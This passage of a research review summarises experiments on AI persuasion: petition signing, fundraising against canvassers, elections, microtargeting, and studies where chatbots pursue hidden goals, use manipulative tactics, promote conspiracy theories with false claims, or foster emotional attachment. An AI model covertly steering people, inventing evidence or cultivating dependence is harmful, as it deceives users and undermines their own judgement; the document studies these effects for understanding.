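Better evidence comes from experiments that assign the AI's instructions at random. In the levers study, telling models to use facts and evidence worked best of the strategies tested. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found the same in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), where the AI sought support for a petition. The information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts. Such a prompt changes which arguments a model makes as well as how many facts it includes, so there is good evidence that information changes attitudes but weaker evidence that the number of claims does. A cleaner test would vary that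 number at random while keeping length and speed the same.

### Signing a petition

The two petition experiments also measured what people did, which most campaigns care about more than a rating on a scale. They involved 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. It was instructed not to reveal this aim. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form.

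In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. Effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave an extra 8p, or 4.9% of their bonus, to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, the share who directed a 25p donation to it rose by 6.1 points.

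The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led most people to sign. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. The information prompt did well on attitudes both times, but it gave no advantage for signing in the first experiment and was the least effective strategy for signing in the second:

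| Strategy (second experiment) | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| All strategies available, with the AI choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition and so needed reasons to. The increase in signing came mainly from participants who already supported it but needed a push to sign.

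A moderate correlation is still possible despite the near-zero estimates, which come from only 15 points in the first experiment and eight in the second. The 95% intervals are wide, running from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which would make a real link hard to detect. The finding about the information prompt is firmer because it rests on random assignment and the second experiment tested it on a new sample.

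This means that the curve for claims should not be used to forecast action. A campaign could triple the number of facts its chatbot gives and change more opinions, yet get no more signatures. Better technique may not add much either, since the best strategy beat the worst by only 7.5 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to talk at all is the main obstacle.

Better models might still help. The same information prompt raised signing by about 12 points in September 2025 and by 16 in March 2026, when the researchers used newer versions of Claude and Gemini. But they had also replaced two of the eight petitions with others on more prominent issues, so the newer models may not have caused the increase.

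### Raising money against professionals

In the fourth experiment of the expert comparison, 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The cause suited the canvassers, because their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

The AI raised the average donation by 17.2p compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The gap of 10.8p is well established (95% interval 6.4p to 15.1p), but the ratio of the two effects is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anything from almost nothing to 12.8p.

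Drawing on the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, instead of using the prompt that works best on attitudes. Information therefore still played a part, but it was about the act of giving. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion strategies they were asked about, including six it had not been told to use. Higher ratings on every strategy may reflect a generally good impression of the AI, so they do not identify what made people give.

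The stakes were low because the money was a bonus participants had only just received. The canvassers also had to persuade by text, without being seen or heard. Earlier studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, but nobody has repeated this comparison with canvassers working door to door.

### Choosing a candidate

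Opinions on policy are also easier to move than a choice between presidential candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could influence that choice in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

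*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Support for the AI's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality, and the AI shifted its candidate's opponents more than its candidate's supporters.

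Larger figures in news reports often refer only to opposition voters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an article on this research and the levers study, reports that these voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. A campaign would get an effect closer to that if it could talk only to its opponents' supporters, but would get the lower average if it talked to everybody.

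The advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested raised a candidate's favourability by the equivalent of about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. By that rough conversion, the AI's average effect was still about twice as large, though the conversation took much more of each person's time.

When Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Kalla and Broockman found the same gap between ballot measures and general elections in human campaigning. Voters' existing commitments seem to limit an AI much as they limit a canvasser. The 13.9 points in the expert comparison are therefore a poor guide to elections between well-known parties, even for voters who complete a whole conversation.

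Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes in a summary of the research. That may have made some of them wary or attracted people who were happy to be argued with.

### What remains after months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the expert comparison the same questions again. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, which is also the share assumed in the illustrative campaign at the start. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

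Most of the loss probably comes early. In the levers study, about 39% of the effect remained after one month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure in the American election experiment at about a third. A fall from about 39% after one month to 15% after ten means that, after the first month, the effect halves roughly every six months. If it kept shrinking by 60% a month, virtually nothing would be left after ten. These figures come from different studies and questions, but they suggest that a small part of the change is quite durable.

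The lasting effect could matter a lot if it accumulates across conversations. If each conversation on a new aspect of an issue had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, five would add up to 9.5, which is more than an elite debater's immediate effect. If later conversations mostly repeated the same facts, the total might stay close to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future work, and a single follow-up after one conversation cannot distinguish the two cases.

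Participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 after a median of 4.5 months and could again donate some of it. The researchers detected no remaining effect. However, if 15% of the original effect had survived, it would have been worth less than 3p, which is too small to detect reliably when even the original estimate had a margin of error of about 6p either way. The result therefore does not show that effects on donations fade faster than effects on attitudes.

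The follow-up was not preregistered, and its result depends on which participants agreed to return. But ten-month measurements are rare in this research, and this one is a reason to lower any forecast in which the immediate effect lasts until polling day. A campaign that talks to voters the week before an election loses much less of the effect than one that starts in the spring.

### Whether passing the experts changes anything

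As models improve, their effect on the people they persuade seems to grow smoothly, without a jump when they pass human experts. Tadepalli describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans, with large differences between models, formats and topics. By 2026 the best models were more persuasive than every human group that Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. Those groups' effects ranged only from 4.7 to 9.7 points, so a steadily improving model would pass them one after another. At the rate the levers study estimates across all models, closing the 3.6-point gap between an ordinary person and an elite debater would take about 180 times as much compute, or a little over three years if compute grows fivefold a year. No experiment shows voters reacting differently once a model passes the debaters' level.

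A threshold is more likely in decisions about whom to employ, though even there quality is only part of the comparison. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £23, while running the model in Chen and colleagues' trial cost about five cents per conversation. A campaign interested only in the cost per person persuaded could have preferred AI long before it was better than a professional. Outperforming experts matters more when a single conversation is worth a great deal, as with a major donor or a negotiation, because a client would pay much more for the better advocate. In those settings people usually meet in person and already know each other, and the experiments covered neither condition.

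The gain from using an AI persuader depends on whom it replaces. Opinion moves 5.9 points further if the AI replaces a canvasser, and about 9 points further if it replaces an ordinary volunteer. If nobody would otherwise have spoken to the voter, the AI's whole effect is a gain. The largest additions to total persuasion should therefore come from conversations that no human was available to hold, where even an AI no better than an average volunteer would have added something.

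Expert persuaders have also always been scarce, while a model can hold thousands of conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues expect a surplus of skilled advocacy, which could help a small charity or a defendant without a lawyer as well as a government or a large company. They add that even if every campaign had equal access to the models, the companies building them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. That influence would grow gradually as a larger share of advocacy passes through a few companies' models, even if those models are no better than the best human persuader.

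## Experiments on personalised messages and microtargeting

No campaign could afford to have people write a different message for every voter, but an AI system can do it cheaply. "Microtargeting" covers several practices, and evidence about one does not settle whether the others work. A campaign can select the existing message most likely to persuade a particular group, have a model write a new message based on a person's data, or use a chatbot that adapts its arguments during a conversation.

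### Selecting from existing messages

In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested matching advertisements to viewers, as MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements about a policy or read only basic information about it. The policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on people with given characteristics. They then showed more than 5,000 people either no advertisement, the one that had done best overall, one picked at random, or one the model had selected for them.

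Selecting advertisements by a single characteristic of the viewer, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using up to four characteristics gave no further benefit. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller still in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign, so the 70% is better read as the gain possible in favourable conditions than as a typical one. The gain is also small in absolute terms. If the best advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, the selected ones would move it by 3.4.

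Comparing targeted messages with the best single advertisement is a demanding test, because some advertisements work better than others on everybody. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people. It found small but meaningful differences between advertisements. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited help in explaining these differences, so campaigns have to test their messages to find the good ones.

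### What the targeted message competes against

Studies of targeting seem to disagree partly because they compare it with different things. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups, and a campaign has three messages that move support by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

| Message | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
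| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A campaign that targets perfectly sends A to group 1, B to group 2 and C to group 3, for an average effect of 4.67 points. How impressive this looks depends on the alternative:

| Alternative to targeting | Average effect | Gain from targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets a message meant for another group | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Each person gets a random message | 3.00 | 1.67 |
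| Everyone gets message A | 4.00 | 0.67 |

One point of the 1.67-point gain over random messages comes from no longer sending people weak messages, which requires no personal data. If all three groups responded like the average person, targeting would do no better than sending everyone message A, but it would still beat random messages by one point.

Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used the random comparison during the 2020 US presidential election. According to *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, a presentation of the design, 1,500 people saw one of five advertisements at random, and their answers trained a model that picked an advertisement for each of 900 others. The effect of targeting was the difference between the two groups' answers. With this design, targeting would appear to work even if the model gave all 900 people the same strong advertisement.

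For a campaign, the relevant comparison is between targeted messages and the best single message, because any campaign with enough data to build a targeting model already has enough to find its best message.

### Why finer groups add less

Dividing people further helps only if the new groups respond best to different messages. Suppose the campaign splits group 1 into men and women. If message A moves women by 4 points and men by 6, while B moves them by 3 and 1, both should still get A and the split gains nothing. If instead A moves women by 3 points and B by 4, women should get B. This adds one point for a sixth of the population, or 0.17 points overall, compared with 0.67 for the original division into three. Each further split affects a smaller share of people, so it adds less unless those people react very differently from the rest of their group.

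The limit of this process is a campaign that knows exactly how each person would react. Suppose message A beats message B by an average of d points, and the size of this lead varies between people along a bell curve with standard deviation s. Sending each person the better message, instead of sending everyone A, then gains:

**gain = s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)**

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. For d = 1:

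| Variation between people (s, points) | Share of people better moved by B | Gain over sending everyone A (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 |

Even perfect knowledge of every voter is of almost no use for targeting messages if people react alike. Coppock and colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to advertisements in much the same way.

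Personalising messages helps only to the extent that different messages work best on different people. Some people may be easier to persuade whatever the message, which helps a campaign decide whom to contact but not what to send them. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalysed the data from one microtargeting experiment and found that people differed hugely in how persuasive they considered the advertisements. The advertisements differed much less from one another, and personalisation made the smallest difference.

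*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that averages can hide effects on particular groups. But Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a large digital advertising campaign in a presidential election and concluded that its effect on turnout likely varied only modestly between types of voter.

Dividing people into smaller groups also makes it harder to find out which messages work. If a campaign tests 20 messages on 23,000 people in two groups, about 575 people in each group see each message. With 16 groups, the number falls to about 72. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the standard error on each average rises from about 1 point to about 3. The campaign would then often choose a message that scored best in the test by chance.

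### Writing a message from personal data

A model can write a message for each person without a stock of tested messages, but it has to guess from a few facts what would persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested how well GPT-4 could do this in July 2023. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten personal details, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote each person in the main group a message of about 200 words, using between one and nine of these details. Other participants received a message that GPT-4 had written without any personal data, one based on false details, or no message.

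| Position argued for | Accurate data (pp) | No data (pp) | False data (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the personalised messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. Each additional detail used to personalise a message added 0.13 points, which Hackenburg and Margetts could not distinguish from zero, and nine details worked no better than one.

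The best arguments for a policy may be the ones that appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. Messages based on false data had only half the effect of generic ones, so a campaign with poor records could be less persuasive if it personalises its messages.

Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic text the "best message", but they did not choose it by testing several messages. If a campaign did that, its personalised messages would have to beat a stronger generic one.

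Other studies have also found no clear advantage for microtargeting. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither microtargeted messages nor interactive conversations did demonstrably better than a single generic message. An article on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes a test on climate policy, where a single message should work less well because different groups prefer different measures. Very finely targeted messages still were not uniquely persuasive.

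Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, seem to contradict this, since they conclude that microtargeting works and that AI can automate it. They used a language model to score how well each of ten real political advertisements from Facebook would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes seeking out new experiences. More than 1,200 British participants took a personality test and rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the participant's openness and the advertisement's openness score.

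The researchers then had AI models rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. A mismatch lowered scores by 0.01 points for GPT-3's versions, which was not quite significant, and by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's. The match mattered more for ChatGPT's versions than for GPT-3's, but less than for the original advertisements. Both models date from early 2023 or before, so these figures are not a guide to current systems.

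Simchon and colleagues calculate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But the calculation counts people whose rating of an advertisement would pass the middle of the scale, and someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. The experiments also compared well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones, the comparison that produced the largest gap in the worked example. Matched advertisements can beat mismatched ones while doing no better than a good generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts also found a larger effect with accurate data (4.8 points) than with false data (3.1 points), although the difference was not significant.

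Any advantage from matching may survive disclosure. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on targeted and non-targeted advertisements, with and without a pop-up warning. Orchinik and Rand's warnings cut a chatbot's total effect by about half, but the two results are compatible because a warning could make both kinds of advertisement less persuasive and leave the gap between them unchanged.

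### Adapting during a conversation

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. According to PsyPost, the preregistered experiment had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind had basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. If a human without the information would succeed 50 times out of 100, GPT-4 with it would succeed about 64 times.

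This comparison changes both the debater and the access to personal information, so it can't isolate the effect of the information. Without personal information, GPT-4 had no statistically significant lead over human opponents, but it may still have had a lead too small to establish. Only a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information would measure what the information added.

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger scale, personalising conversations in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model how strongly the participant agreed with the policy before the conversation and what reasons they had given. The researchers also trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political details, and used the same data to train the separate model that chose the most promising reply at each turn.

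Across all three methods, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average gain is about 5% of the effect without personalisation. On the study's curve for all models, slightly less than a doubling of compute would add the same amount.

The chatbots without personal data could also adapt to participants, since they read everything the participants wrote and could answer objections as they came up. The experiment therefore measured only how much personal data adds to a conversation, and the small gain does not show that adapting to a person is useless. A few minutes of conversation may reveal most of what is useful in the data.

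It is less clear how much the adapting itself contributes. The levers study found conversations more persuasive than written messages, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* did not. One difference is that the conversations in the second study included motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot draws out a person's own reasons to change. This was often the least effective technique, according to PsyPost (2026). The benefit of conversation in the levers study may also have come partly from the amount of information, because a nine-minute conversation could contain many more facts than a 200-word message.

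In a more recent experiment, *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk to GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. The model received each person's answers to a questionnaire on five moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, and built its arguments around the ones they cared about most. After about six exchanges, support for transgender rights was between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations higher than in the control group, depending on the question. A week later, most of the gain seemed to be fading, and the researchers describe the loss as substantial.

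No group had a generic conversation, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment cannot show how much the tailoring contributed. They found that opinions changed more in conversations that matched the person's values more closely, but this is a correlation, and a person who is already sympathetic may be easier to match. In the levers study, telling models to appeal to participants' moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. Dropout may also have biased the results, because 12.2% of people assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group, though the estimates held up when the researchers adjusted for this.

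### What a chatbot could learn over months

All of these experiments gave the model a short profile or a single conversation. An assistant that someone uses every day can learn much more, and the person may come to trust it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

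Perceived closeness to the chatbot rose from roughly 3.9 to 4.5 points over the five days, at much the same rate in all three groups. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful, whether or not it had information about them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure rather than personalisation. The evidence against personalisation as the cause is stronger than the evidence for repeated exposure, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot but gave everyone five sessions. Some of the change could therefore reflect practice with the questions or the different topic each day.

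Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. After the first session, their willingness was 0.34 points lower with the memory version and 0.39 points lower with the questionnaire version. The researchers suggest that people may be put off by a machine that seems to know too much. This can't explain the result for the memory version, which had no memories on the first day. Its instructions on how to personalise are a likelier cause, as the researchers note. By the fifth day, the gap for the questionnaire version had shrunk by about half.

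The number of personal details people shared rose about 60% faster per session with the memory version of the chatbot than with no personalisation, although they did not report more intimate conversations. This result was exploratory, but it suggests a possible feedback loop in which people share more with a chatbot that remembers more, giving it more details to store.

That loop would strengthen persuasion only if the extra information helped. In experiments so far, messages tailored to four or nine characteristics have been no more persuasive than messages tailored to one. But months of conversation could supply a different kind of data, such as which arguments have changed the person's mind before. A chatbot with that record could predict the person's reactions from their past ones instead of inferring them from age or party.

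A chatbot with memory could also avoid repeating its arguments. If the lasting effects of several conversations add up only when each brings new arguments, a fifth conversation with such a chatbot could add much more than one with a chatbot that starts afresh. Single-session experiments cannot detect this. The study by Akbulut and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it lasted five days, concerned personal advice and did not try to change anyone's political views.

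### What cheaper messages change

AI makes it affordable to write separate messages for small groups. If a new version of a message costs $500 to write, it adds 50 cents per person for a group of 1,000 and $5 per person for a group of 100. With AI, it adds almost nothing in either case. But dividing an audience further tends to help least when the groups are already small, which is also where AI saves the most per person.

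Writing was also never the main expense. Most of what Chen and colleagues paid per conversation went to recruiting people. If personal data makes a conversation 5% more persuasive, as in the levers study, it is worth at most about 19 cents per conversation to a campaign with the same costs. Buying the data for less would make sense, but it would still raise the total effect by only 5%.

Good data on political persuasion remains hard to get. As David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News, a platform that targets advertisements for a product can see who bought it and keep improving its targeting. A campaign rarely learns whether an advertisement changed anyone's opinion or vote. Cheaper text does not solve this problem. A campaign might do better to use cheap text for many generic messages and spend its money on testing them.

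Users of AI assistants give the companies that run them attention and personal details while getting help. If long memory turns out to make persuasion much stronger, those companies could use it at very little extra cost, while a campaign that buys advertisements would still have to pay to start each conversation with a stranger.

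## Experiments on manipulation and false claims

Most of the chatbots described so far tried to persuade people with facts and evidence. Someone willing to deceive has more options, such as frightening people, inventing evidence or offering a chatbot that poses as a friend. If these methods work better than honest argument, or improve faster as models become more capable, forecasts based on honest persuasion will be too low.

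### Counting techniques and measuring effects

Manipulation is harder to measure than persuasion, because a person who changes their mind may have been convinced by a good argument or by a trick. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how much a conversation with the model changes people's beliefs and choices, whichever techniques it used. A model could start using manipulative techniques more often without having more effect on people, or the reverse.

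The researchers estimated propensity by having a language model check each reply for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The checker was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on borderline ones, so the counts are approximate.

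Measuring how effectively AI influences people requires human participants. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) argues for randomised trials because influence depends on the user, the setting and the length of the interaction as well as the model.

### Policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave their opinion of a policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. One group then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. One version of the chatbot had instructions to use manipulative techniques, while the other had instructions not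 to deceive people or invent information.

Afterwards, participants made a final choice and could spend bonus money in line with it.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a political cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
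| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows cover only people who began on the opposite side. The chatbots had their largest effects in finance, which was also the only subject where they significantly changed what people did with their money.

The cards were one-sided too, so these differences show only what a conversation adds to biased reading material and understate the total effect of manipulation. The topics are also hard to compare, because the health cards, which looked like focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive, and participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. A better health chatbot might have done as well as the financial one.

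People in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing views but more likely to take action or spend money. These differences show that results from one country may not apply in another. However, the comparisons combine people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, so they do not show where the AI had the largest effect.

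### Whether more manipulation means more influence

In the policy experiments, the chatbot used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on 3 of 12 outcomes, two of them in health.

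Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People changed their minds less in conversations that contained them, and more in those where the chatbot vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants talked to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful solution, or one with the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

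In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, and 41.5% with the one that had tactics as well. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, both far below that rate.

The tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people whose assistant had the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. But each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. Even the assistant without the list was instructed to consider each person's vulnerabilities.

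In both studies, most of the effect came from giving the chatbot a hidden goal. This makes manipulation easy, because telling a chatbot to favour one product takes no expertise. It also means that when a new model uses more manipulative techniques than the last, this is weak evidence that it influences people more.

### Promoting conspiracy theories

False claims could be more powerful than emotional pressure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI was allowed to make things up, except in the experiment where it was told to be accurate. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

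| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Share of claims rated false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, as released | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

Without the accuracy instruction, these models raised belief about as well as they lowered it. The experiments had no group that skipped the conversation, but earlier research with the same method found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something else.

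Arguments against conspiracy theories were more likely than arguments for them to change people's beliefs by a large amount. In the experiment on GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. However, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. People may therefore keep using a chatbot that misleads them, at least until they find out.

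Persuasion did not clearly increase with the rate of false claims. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Gemini but had a larger estimated effect. When GPT-4o had no instruction to be accurate, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. An AI can mislead by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time would find little to correct.

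### Accuracy instructions and corrections

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced how much it increased belief in conspiracy theories by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and had little effect on its ability to argue against them. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was meant to argue for a theory, the model didn't do so. It often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as without the instruction. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the reduction in its effect, and the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory account for the rest.

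Corrections worked even better. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were told that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, and the second AI had a full transcript of the false claims. People who encounter false claims in everyday life are unlikely to get such a precise or prompt rebuttal.

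In the experiment on the newest models, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. If people behave this way on real platforms, false beliefs will spread less readily than corrections, so they would have a lower R in the contagion model described earlier.

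### Attachment to AI companions

An AI companion that people come to depend on could influence them repeatedly, whereas a one-time deception may change their minds only once. In trials run by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how such attachment develops (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

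Researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with simulated emotions and claims of lived experience. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Over time, people enjoyed the warm versions less but wanted them more. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations rose with every version, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The warm versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, but had no detectable benefit for emotional or social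 health.

Attachment rose with warmth and then fell, peaking at about 0.5 on a warmth scale from −1 to 1. The warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that this kind of behaviour increased by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. If that trend continues, attachment should increase for a while and then decrease, unless developers stop near the peak because users like that level best.

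Other trials give mixed evidence on how habit-forming companions are. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found more emotional dependence among people who used a chatbot more each day. But participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavy use.

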